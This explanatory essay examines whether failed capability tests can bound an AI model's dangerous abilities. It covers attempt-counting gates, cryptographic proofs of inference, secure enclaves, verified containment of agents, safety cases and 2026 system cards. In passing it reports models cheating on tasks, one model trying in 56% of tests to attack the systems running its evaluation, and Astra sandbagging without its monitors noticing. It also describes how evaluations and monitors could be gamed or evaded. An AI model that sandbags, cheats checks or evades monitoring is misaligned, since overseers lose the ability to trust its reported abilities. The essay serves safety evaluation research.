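A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash has to cover the settings as well as the weights, because the same weights can leak email addresses at different rates under different rules for choosing tokens. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar check for a public agency. The check combines hashes of the weights, the prompt template and the program that runs the model, and compares them with a list that the agency signed and published in advance, so the agency can't change its definition of the approved system afterwards.

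The gate adds one to the count before each attempt starts, so an attempt that crashes halfway still counts. If the developer runs several copies of the gate, the copies need to share a counter, since two copies with separate counters would allow 40 attempts. "At most 20 attempts take place" is then a provable property of a few lines of code.

| Condition of the tests | What software around the model can do |
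|---|---|
| Weights, settings and prompt template | Enforce: refuse if the hash differs |
| Tools | Enforce: pass on calls only to listed tools |
| Token limit and number of attempts | Enforce: count, then stop |
| A fresh start for each attempt | Enforce for the model's memory, but not for the user's notes |
| Tasks like those in the tests | Monitor |
| No attacker with a better method | Neither enforce nor monitor reliably |

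The user's notes are a problem because someone can save a map of the network from the first attempt and paste it into the second. The developer could prevent this by accepting only a network address from the user and fixing the rest of the prompt. Accepting fewer kinds of input often turns a condition that software can only monitor into one it can enforce, but it also makes the model less useful. A gate also doesn't restrict anyone who has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model without it.

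### How much does monitoring help?

The old file servers appeared in 1% of the test networks. Suppose the gate counts the networks that have one and raises an alarm at the second. If the networks in use resemble the test networks, the chance of a false alarm within 20 attempts is about 1.7%. If half of the networks in use have an old file server, the alarm comes at the fourth attempt on average. A model that always breaks into such networks will have broken into the first one before the alarm.

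Monitoring limits how long the developer relies on a false premise, but harm may occur before it raises an alarm. Monitoring also requires the developer to know which feature to count. A developer who knew that old file servers mattered could instead set the gate to refuse networks that contain them.

The gate should also stop at the first successful break-in. If the theorem's premises hold, the chance of any success in 20 attempts is at most 2%, so a success is good evidence that one of the premises is false.

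### Proving a score without revealing the model

So far the developer runs the gate, and everyone else has to trust the developer. An outsider would want to check that the model got the reported score and that the same model is now answering requests. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, warn that a company could give a model safety training that lowers its performance, publish the safety results, and then serve the version without that training.

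Their remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the weights $W$, and the public values are their hash $h$, an input $x$ and an output $y$. The developer proves that it knows weights for which

$$H(W) = h \quad\text{and}\quad f(x, W) = y,$$

where $f$ is the computation that the model performs. For an evaluation, it publishes one such proof for each test input, all with the same $h$. A user who later doubts an answer can ask for a proof about that answer and compare the hashes.

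Users need to challenge only some of the answers. If an auditor has a 10% chance of picking each of the 20 attempts, a developer who swapped the model for all of them has an 88% chance of being caught, compared with 10% for one who swapped it once. South and colleagues suggest paying users a reward when an audit fails, equal to the cost of a proof divided by the probability of an audit.

A proof made after the fact is slightly weaker than one made when the output was produced. It shows that the developer has a model that can produce $y$ from $x$, but not whether that model produced it at the time. This matters especially for a language model, because one that samples from its full vocabulary can produce any text. The proof therefore also has to fix the random numbers used in sampling.

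The developer's null result needs the same precaution. Otherwise the developer could run each task many times and publish valid proofs for only the failures. If an outsider chooses the random numbers after the developer has published the hash, and the simulated network behaves the same way every time, each task has only one transcript to prove.

### What the proofs cost

The system that South and colleagues used in 2024 accepts almost any kind of model, but it was practical only for tiny ones. Generating a proof took 0.3 seconds for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and 2,781 seconds for a language model with 250,000 parameters. For the language model, the prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key file, though checking that proof took under three seconds. The system needs a new proof for each token that a language model generates, so proving a 1,000-token reply would have taken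 about a month without running proofs in parallel.

Systems designed specifically for language models could already handle much larger ones. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, also from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving has since become faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing those tokens and costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. If each of the 3,000 intrusion attempts were a single reply of that length, proving them all would take two weeks on one GPU and cost about $800. An agent that stops to use tools gives many replies per attempt, so the real cost would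 be higher.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a concurrent system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved inference by Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve's developers checked the security of the protocol in Lean, but relied on testing for the programs that implement it. By default, each proof covers a single token, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes as a valid, shorter reply.

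### The model in the proof may not be the model in use

Most of these proofs concern whole numbers, but companies run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. The prover therefore replaces the model with an integer version. Solberg's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model was tested on a standard text collection, and 86.3% of the time it gave the same most likely next token as the original. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

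*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives a more worrying example. In early experiments with the small model TinyLlama, the conversion compressed some internal values to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. The developers fixed this, and now report the proof's soundness separately from how closely the integer model matches the original. A model that produces nonsense would fail all 3,000 intrusion attempts, and every proof of its failures would be valid. The bound would apply to the original model only if that model's developer showed that the conversion had not reduced its capabilities. The simplest solution is to test and serve the same integer model.

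Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the integer version by checking the floating-point computation itself, within a tolerance for rounding. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, and the proof then checks a random sample of it. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ samples find a fault with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

At the default threshold of 50%, a provider can skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every response without failing the check. Lowering the threshold to 10% increases the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073, so a proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

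Song, an independent researcher, chose these defaults to catch providers who want to save money, for example by answering with a smaller model. A developer who wants a null result could instead run the right model at full cost and change one command in each successful attempt. That change would fall far below any of these thresholds, and Song explicitly leaves such small changes out of scope. Checking a sample may be enough to show which model a company is serving, but supporting a claim of 3,000 failures requires checking every token.

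An outsider could detect that a provider has substituted another model without the provider's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) samples many one-token answers from a model and compares their frequencies with those from a trusted copy. If the average difference is above a threshold, the test rejects the claim that the two are the same model. I don't expect this test to detect a version that differs only on intrusion tasks.

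### Secure hardware

A less demanding approach uses special processors. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program and data it loaded.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run whole evaluations this way. The auditor and the model's developer each send encrypted files to the enclave, so neither sees the other's. The enclave runs the audit and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the audit program and the test data to the score. When a user later sends a prompt, a second enclave hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. This is the gate's first check, in a form that an outsider can verify.

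For intrusion tests, an enclave has an important advantage over a proof of inference because it can run the simulated network and the grading rule as well as the model, and attest to all three. The proof covers only what the model wrote in reply to given inputs. An agent's inputs include whatever its tools returned, which the developer could have made up.

The attempt counter is harder because every session in Schnabl and colleagues' design starts in a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage. This gives each attempt the fresh start that the theorem needs, but it also means the enclave cannot count 20 attempts across sessions. The count has to be stored somewhere the operator cannot reset it.

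The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors because the chosen enclaves had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At that speed, a 16,384-token intrusion attempt would take about two and a half hours, and 3,000 attempts would occupy one machine for ten months. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices they list, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, differ by a factor of 48. The 21.7 figure matches their price for the same processors without an enclave. They expect GPUs with secure hardware to reduce the factor to about five.

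Memory limits also meant that the audit had to use a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The protocol lets a developer attest that the copy came from the full model, deploy the full model, and present the audit as a valid approximation. An upper bound on a dangerous capability obtained this way may be too low, because the weaker copy may fail tasks that the full model can complete.

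An attestation also requires trust in the company that made the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the test data.

### A certified score can still be meaningless

Neither a cryptographic proof nor an attestation makes a test more valid. South and colleagues write that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and point out that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmark and then honestly serve that model. Low scores are even easier to produce. A developer could use a weak prompt, allow too few tokens, or test a model that refuses every request, and then truthfully prove that the model failed.

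GPT-5.4 appeared to score 0.3% on the security benchmark described earlier because every request had returned an error message. If that benchmark program had run in an enclave, the chip would have signed the score, and the signature would have been correct because the program did produce that number. Certificates can establish the parts of the developer's premise that state which model, prompts and test networks were involved and how many attempts failed. They provide no evidence that attackers lack a better method or that $B$, the factor linking testing to use, is small.

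### When does the bound lapse?

Fine-tuning ends the guarantee immediately, because the premise is about a model that is no longer running. The gate detects the change from the new hash. But it responds the same way to a harmless correction and to training on a thousand solved intrusions, so the developer will want a way to renew the bound without repeating all 3,000 attempts.

The developer might try to prove what the fine-tuning consisted of. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports zero-knowledge proofs for the main computations in a common fine-tuning method: passing data through the model, calculating the corrections and updating the weights. The proofs took between 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof can link the new hash to the old one, but it does not limit what the model learned. A single demonstration was enough to unlock hidden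 abilities in some of the password-locked models. The developer therefore needs new tests unless the original ones included fine-tuning for intrusions, which would give it a better argument that a milder update left the bound intact.

A new tool has a similar effect. A model that could not work out a password may succeed once it can call a program that guesses passwords. The gate catches this too, as long as the tool has to be on the list. A change to a listed tool is easier to miss. A search engine may keep the same name but return a manual published after the tests. The developer could freeze a copy of the search index and include its hash, but few users would want a search engine that never updates.

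The gate cannot detect what people do with the model's output elsewhere. A user can copy an answer into another model, run a suggested command on another computer, or ask a human expert to complete the step the model always fails.

### Two harmless systems can be harmful together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal proof that testing components separately is not enough to show that a system is safe. A system starts with a set $A$ of capabilities and has rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one". Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, the set of all capabilities the system can reach. The system is safe if its closure contains nothing from a forbidden set.

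The main theorem states that two safe systems can be unsafe in combination. Suppose one model can find a password but cannot log in with it, and another can log in but cannot find passwords. The only rule is that both abilities together give access to the protected file:

$$\{\text{find},\ \text{log in}\} \rightarrow \{\text{read file}\}.$$

The two models succeed every time when they work together, although each fails every attempt alone. This example proves the theorem, which claims only that such a pair exists. It also applies to statistical bounds, because both models could have a success rate of exactly zero when tested separately, and no number of separate tests would reveal what they can do together.

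Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about this kind of failure, and that the example is deliberately simple. The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. This suggests that such rules are common in ordinary tool use, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

Several of the paper's other theorems are wrong, and the three-capability example refutes one of them. Theorem 8.4 states that the number of capabilities gained has diminishing returns, so adding two capabilities together should gain no more than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from nothing, "find" adds one capability and "log in" adds one, but together they add three, because they also unlock "read file". Spera uses this theorem to derive a guarantee for a method that always picks the capability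 with the largest immediate gain, so that guarantee fails too. The method would pass over two capabilities that add little separately but unlock a hundred others together.

A minimal unsafe set is one that is unsafe but becomes safe if any one capability is removed. An obvious fast way to recognise such a set is to compute its closure, then compute it again with each capability left out in turn. For a set of 50 capabilities this takes 51 computations, each of which Spera's own algorithm completes in time proportional to the size of the rules. Yet Theorem 9.4 states that recognising minimal unsafe sets is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP.

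A third error affects the paper's proposed audit, which is meant to list every capability that a system could safely acquire. The proof that the audit is complete fails because it relies on Lemma 10.1, which is false. According to the lemma, any safe new capability is the only missing ingredient of some rule. One counterexample is a capability that appears in no rule. Another is a capability that is one of two missing ingredients, since acquiring it alone completes no rule.

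The main theorem does not depend on any of these results, so a developer can rely on it, but only to conclude that separate bounds do not combine into a joint bound. Showing that a combination is safe would require a complete list of the rules, and Spera's framework assumes that list is available. One missing rule can make an unsafe combination look safe. Testing combinations directly does not require the list, but 20 models form 190 pairs and more than a million groups, and users may add systems that the developer does not know about.

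### Proving what the software allows

The alternative is to leave the model's capabilities out of the premises altogether. Moon and Varshney allow the model to attempt anything and prove that the software around it carries out only permitted actions. Suppose the software is in state $s$ when the model issues action $a$. The software then produces an outside effect $e$, such as reading a file, and moves to state $s'$. If it rejects the action, $e$ is "no effect". A policy $\Pi$ determines which steps are acceptable, and the theorem's conclusion is

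$$\forall\, a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots \;\; \forall i: \quad \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}).$$

The first quantifier covers every possible sequence of actions, including any that a more capable model would take, so the guarantee also holds for that model.

The proof for the gate's counter uses an invariant, like the proof for the lift. The count starts at zero and rises by one only when it is below 20, so it never exceeds 20, whatever the model requests.

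Real software has too many details for so direct an argument, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of it. One is detailed, and the other is a simplified model in which the policy is easier to prove. Their Theorem 3.2 requires proofs of the following:

- The simplified model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions.
- The two descriptions start in corresponding states.
- For every step of the detailed description, the simplified model has a step with the same action, a corresponding effect and a corresponding next state.
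- Whenever the simplified step obeys its policy, the detailed step obeys the real one.

For each run of the detailed description, the proof of the theorem builds the matching simplified run one step at a time, using the same actions. The simplified run obeys its policy, so each step of the detailed run obeys the real policy. This proof is short, and most of the work is in proving that a particular program meets the four requirements.

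Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to do this for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. They represent the AI model as a procedure with no body. They specify only that it returns one of four kinds of action, so any proof Dafny accepts must hold for all four. The final lemma establishes that every recorded file path starts with the name of an approved folder, that every recorded tool call is on an approved list, and that the number of steps never exceeds a maximum. The step limit is the same kind of rule as the 20-attempt stop. Dafny checked each part of the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

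If the developer had a proof like this for its gate, it could replace the theorem's second premise, that at most 20 attempts take place, with a proved property of the software. It could also do without the first premise, the 0.1% success rate, by proving that the software connects only to networks on an approved list. Even a model that was excellent at intrusions could then not reach any other network through that software.

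### What the containment proof assumes

The guarantee applies to the real world only if every outside effect passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and the theorem assumes it. If the agent can also open files or network connections by another route, the proof does not cover those actions. Nor does it cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the program that runs the compiled code. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts the whole process from a lower layer of the system, to limit the damage from such faults.

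The interface also has to be narrow. A policy of "only approved tools" would still let the model do almost anything if one of those tools accepted any command a user could type. The intrusion tests probably gave the model such a tool, since it is hard to break into a network without one. If so, the developer would have to enforce its list of networks at the connection, where software can check the destination of each message regardless of which command produced it.

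A narrow interface still needs the right policy. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and added three automatic checks to reject specifications that were empty or too weak. One of their two example agents read documents from an approved list, but the policy template had fields only for files and tool calls. When the language model was given the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty at every step. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read. The specification passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each rule applies to at least one reachable case.

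Some harms involve no forbidden action. The software can check which tool a model calls, but it does not evaluate the meaning of what the model writes, so Moon and Varshney exclude deception, manipulation and false statements. The same limit applies when the model gives a user harmful instructions, such as a working intrusion script. The model has only sent a text message, which the policy must allow for the model to be useful. The user can then run the script on a computer that has no gate. Containment can prevent the model from breaking into a network itself, but a guarantee against misuse of its answers also requires a bound on what those answers can contain.

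## What do developers and evaluators claim from capability tests today?

Containment doesn't limit what a model tells its users, so a developer still needs an argument about what those answers could help people do. In 2024 developers were relying mainly on inability arguments, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024). An inability argument is an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a certain harm, even without safeguards. It forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Since 2024, the strongest models have passed many of the tests that developers had used to support inability arguments. Developers have given up the argument for some harms, but they still use it for more severe ones.

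### How an inability argument works

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks. In outline, the developer does the following:

1. It describes the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. Each description names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
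2. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and easy to grade but should need the same skills. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a test system.
3. It estimates how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks, and sets a threshold at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, one tier above the non-expert.
4. It tests the model, alone or with people using it, and the score stays below the threshold.
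5. It concludes that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and that the risk is therefore acceptable.

The logic has two premises:

$$\text{could do the harm} \Rightarrow \text{would pass the tests}, \qquad \text{did not pass the tests}.$$

Together the two premises imply that the model could not do the harm. A null result such as the 3,000 failures supplies the second premise, and most of the template defends the first. Goemans and colleagues attach a side-claim to each step, for instance that the proxy tasks are adequate or that the evaluators got the model's best performance. They also list reasons each claim might fail. For example, evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on, and a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities that would make its fine-tuning better than the evaluators'.

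Some side-claims have no evidence behind them. One, which Goemans and colleagues label as an assumption, is that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low. They also treat every claim as true once a developer has supported it, and suggest that later work attach probabilities to claims. If an argument needs five side-claims and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%.

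In this template, tests cover only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, the developer has to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary, though Goemans and colleagues admit that the developer would have strong incentives not to do so. They also decline to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, because linking test scores to such a limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve. The 2% in the intrusion theorem is a number of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar argument, explicitly doesn't claim that the argument would be sound even for the next few systems.

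Balesni and colleagues applied inability arguments to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will}).$$

A developer needs to show only that one factor is small, since the product cannot be larger than any of them. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the first factor is small, or the third if the model would be too weak to do harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that lead to the harm, write tasks for each capability, estimate the model's chance of success on each task, and combine the estimates. The graph has to contain every route to the harm, but a graph for the intrusion tasks might include finding a password in a file and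 omit persuading an employee to reveal one.

A developer might argue that its model cannot be sandbagging because it cannot scheme, but that argument is circular when applied to the tests for scheming itself. Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing a series of models at regular steps of general capability. If scores on dangerous tasks suddenly level off or fall while general capability rises, evaluators should investigate.

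They mention that a model's architecture can be grounds for claiming inability without any tests. GPT-2, an early language model, cannot process audio because its architecture has no way to take in audio. Better prompting can't overturn this upper bound. No similar architectural limit rules out hacking by a model that can already read and write code.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra is dangerous

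Balesni and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make as models improved, and this has happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI used to test for dangerous hacking ability with its own capture-the-flag challenges, the type of proxy task in the 2024 template. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has retired these challenges because they are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

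OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for a model that reaches Critical it also requires safeguards during development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a stricter rule from the framework, under which OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

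OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

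Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

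OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They could supervise the model for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

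These successes are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but they involve only one browser and one operating system, so extending the result to "many" critical systems requires some extrapolation. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI has overestimated Astra, it has imposed unnecessary safeguards, which is a far less serious mistake than underestimating the model would be.

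### How OpenAI concluded that Astra is not too dangerous

For biology, OpenAI instead has to argue that Astra lacks a capability. It treats Astra as High, the level at which a model can help novices create known threats, but not as Critical, the level at which it can help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, but then uses low scores to conclude that Astra is below Critical.

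OpenAI applies the High level cautiously. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High even though further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers. On one set of 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, which is below the 80% threshold. Counting the 16 answers that OpenAI classed as refusals or deliberately incomplete raises the score to 90%. The adjusted score is an upper bound on what Astra would have scored without those refusals and incomplete answers, but it does not allow for poor elicitation.

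For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, including runs of a version of Astra trained not to refuse:

| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a modified viral shell will assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
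| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This is an inability argument with the same two premises as before, and its first premise is weak. OpenAI says the skills in the first two tests could reduce trial and error. If a model predicts badly, an expert would then have to run more experiments, but that alone would not make the project impossible. OpenAI also calls its thresholds preliminary. It based those for three of the tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and relied on similar expert guidance for the viral shells.

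SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, found that Astra was the first model to produce usable protein designs within the limits of one of SecureBio's tasks. But on OpenAI's own tests, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting viral shells (0.528 against 0.529) and only slightly better on coronaviruses (0.45 against 0.43), though it was far better at hacking. Under Balesni and colleagues' rule, a plateau like this calls for an investigation. The plateau may have an innocent cause, since skill with software doesn't necessarily help much with predicting biological measurements.

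A very low score on a capability test can mean little, as one test that OpenAI has now retired shows. OpenAI had used it to look for Critical capability, with a threshold of 30%. Astra had to identify the one protein out of five candidates that would bind to a target. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Scores that far below chance probably reflect how the models answered, perhaps by choosing several candidates or none, and are poor evidence about their knowledge of biology.

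OpenAI makes a similar argument about AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which was more than GPT-5.6 Sol fixed but below the level OpenAI had set for High. None of these conclusions comes with an error rate or a limit on the number of attempts, so a developer could not use them in their current form as premises in the intrusion theorem.

### Arguing by comparison with an earlier model

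Anthropic also uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also judges that Opus 5 poses no more risk in this area than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and so applies the protections it already used for Claude Opus 4.8.

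This comparison depends on Anthropic's earlier findings about Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That uncertainty carries over to judgements about later models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for another danger, the automation of AI research, because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

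Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI safety arguments often claim that a system is "no worse than baseline", because evaluators have no fixed standard of correct behaviour to test against. They add that this kind of argument replaces deduction with induction. Each test score is only a lower bound on capability, so the model with the lower score may be more capable.

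In the 2024 buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo looked equally capable with the original prompt, but the Naptime framework substantially raised only GPT-4 Turbo's score. Comparing a new model with an old one therefore supports a safety claim only if better elicitation would not help the new model more.

MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's finding that a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, is below CB-2. Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. MCNAIR notes that the finding depends on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as it knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, with Opus 4.8. Studies with human experts may reflect the real danger more closely than a benchmark does, but they are slow and expensive to repeat for each new model.

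### When the test suite runs out

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures general ability with a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails them to estimate this horizon. It could report only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

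METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on the test. It was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model does its work as intended, but counting it as success is safer when setting a limit on what the model could achieve by any means. The scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and running more attempts would not settle which rule is right.

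Even a precise time horizon would not provide the upper bound a guarantee needs. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks will also complete some longer ones, and an attacker can retry failed tasks.

### Treating a threshold as reached unless it can be ruled out

OpenAI's announcement in August followed a precautionary rule. OpenAI had not shown that Astra was Critical, but it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule that out. Anthropic took the same approach a year earlier, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier, because it could not rule out that the model would help with weapons at the level ASL-3 covers.

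Suppose a model's true capability $C$ lies between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$, and the danger threshold is $T$. A developer could require safeguards only once tests prove the danger, or it could require them until tests exclude it:

$$\text{proof of danger: } L \ge T, \qquad\qquad \text{precaution: } U \ge T.$$

The two policies differ when $L < T \le U$, which is the intrusion developer's situation. Its tests recorded no successes, so the first policy requires nothing of it. It has no upper bound on what a better elicitation method would achieve, so the second policy requires it to treat the model as able to break into networks.

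The precautionary rule is a good response to missing upper bounds because it no longer treats a model's failure on a capability test as permission to release it. The rule can be worth following even when danger is unlikely. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost 100 times as much as adding working safeguards, a developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%.

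But if developers applied the rule strictly, it would cover every model, since evaluations never supply $U$. In practice, they use an inability argument to rule out some level. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in August, but in September it ruled out Critical biological capability because Astra failed four tests. The precautionary rule therefore moves the inability argument to a higher threshold, where the tests are harder and the harm is worse.

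Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, its case rests on the safeguards, which it must also test. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an about even chance of getting past this layer within eight tries. OpenAI has further layers, including classifiers and monitors, so this is not the chance that a real attack would succeed.

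OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a test when the assigned task was too hard. Astra never tried to. This is another null result, but it had a positive control, because GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in adversarial tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it.

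### Margins and declared assumptions

A developer can also leave room for error by setting its threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because attackers may have elicitation methods that evaluators have not seen. The European Union's AI Code of Practice makes a safety margin part of the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but the code does not prescribe its size.

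Choosing the size of the margin is hard because it depends on how far a score could still rise. For GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tests, even a tenfold margin would have been too small. Astra's best score for predicting viral shells is 88% of OpenAI's threshold, which leaves little room for better elicitation to raise the score before it reaches the threshold. A margin is only as reliable as the evidence about how far elicitation could raise the score, and a developer with good evidence of this would already have something close to an upper bound.

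In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators have developers publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that no model could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy task, and that elicitation was adequate.

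To forecast dangerous abilities in future models, developers often look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear first, and plan to stop when they see it. This works only if the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. If evaluators test a model each time its training computation doubles, and the dangerous ability takes 1.5 times as much computation to appear as the precursor, both can emerge between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to predict the size of the gap, or even to be sure that one exists.

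Their proposal would halt development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They think that nobody can yet justify the assumption of adequate elicitation for a model acting on its own, so a regulator who adopted the proposal in full would have to stop work on any system that might be dangerous when acting on its own. A regulator who found this too drastic could still require the list of assumptions, which would at least have made OpenAI defend the step from four failed predictions to "not Critical".

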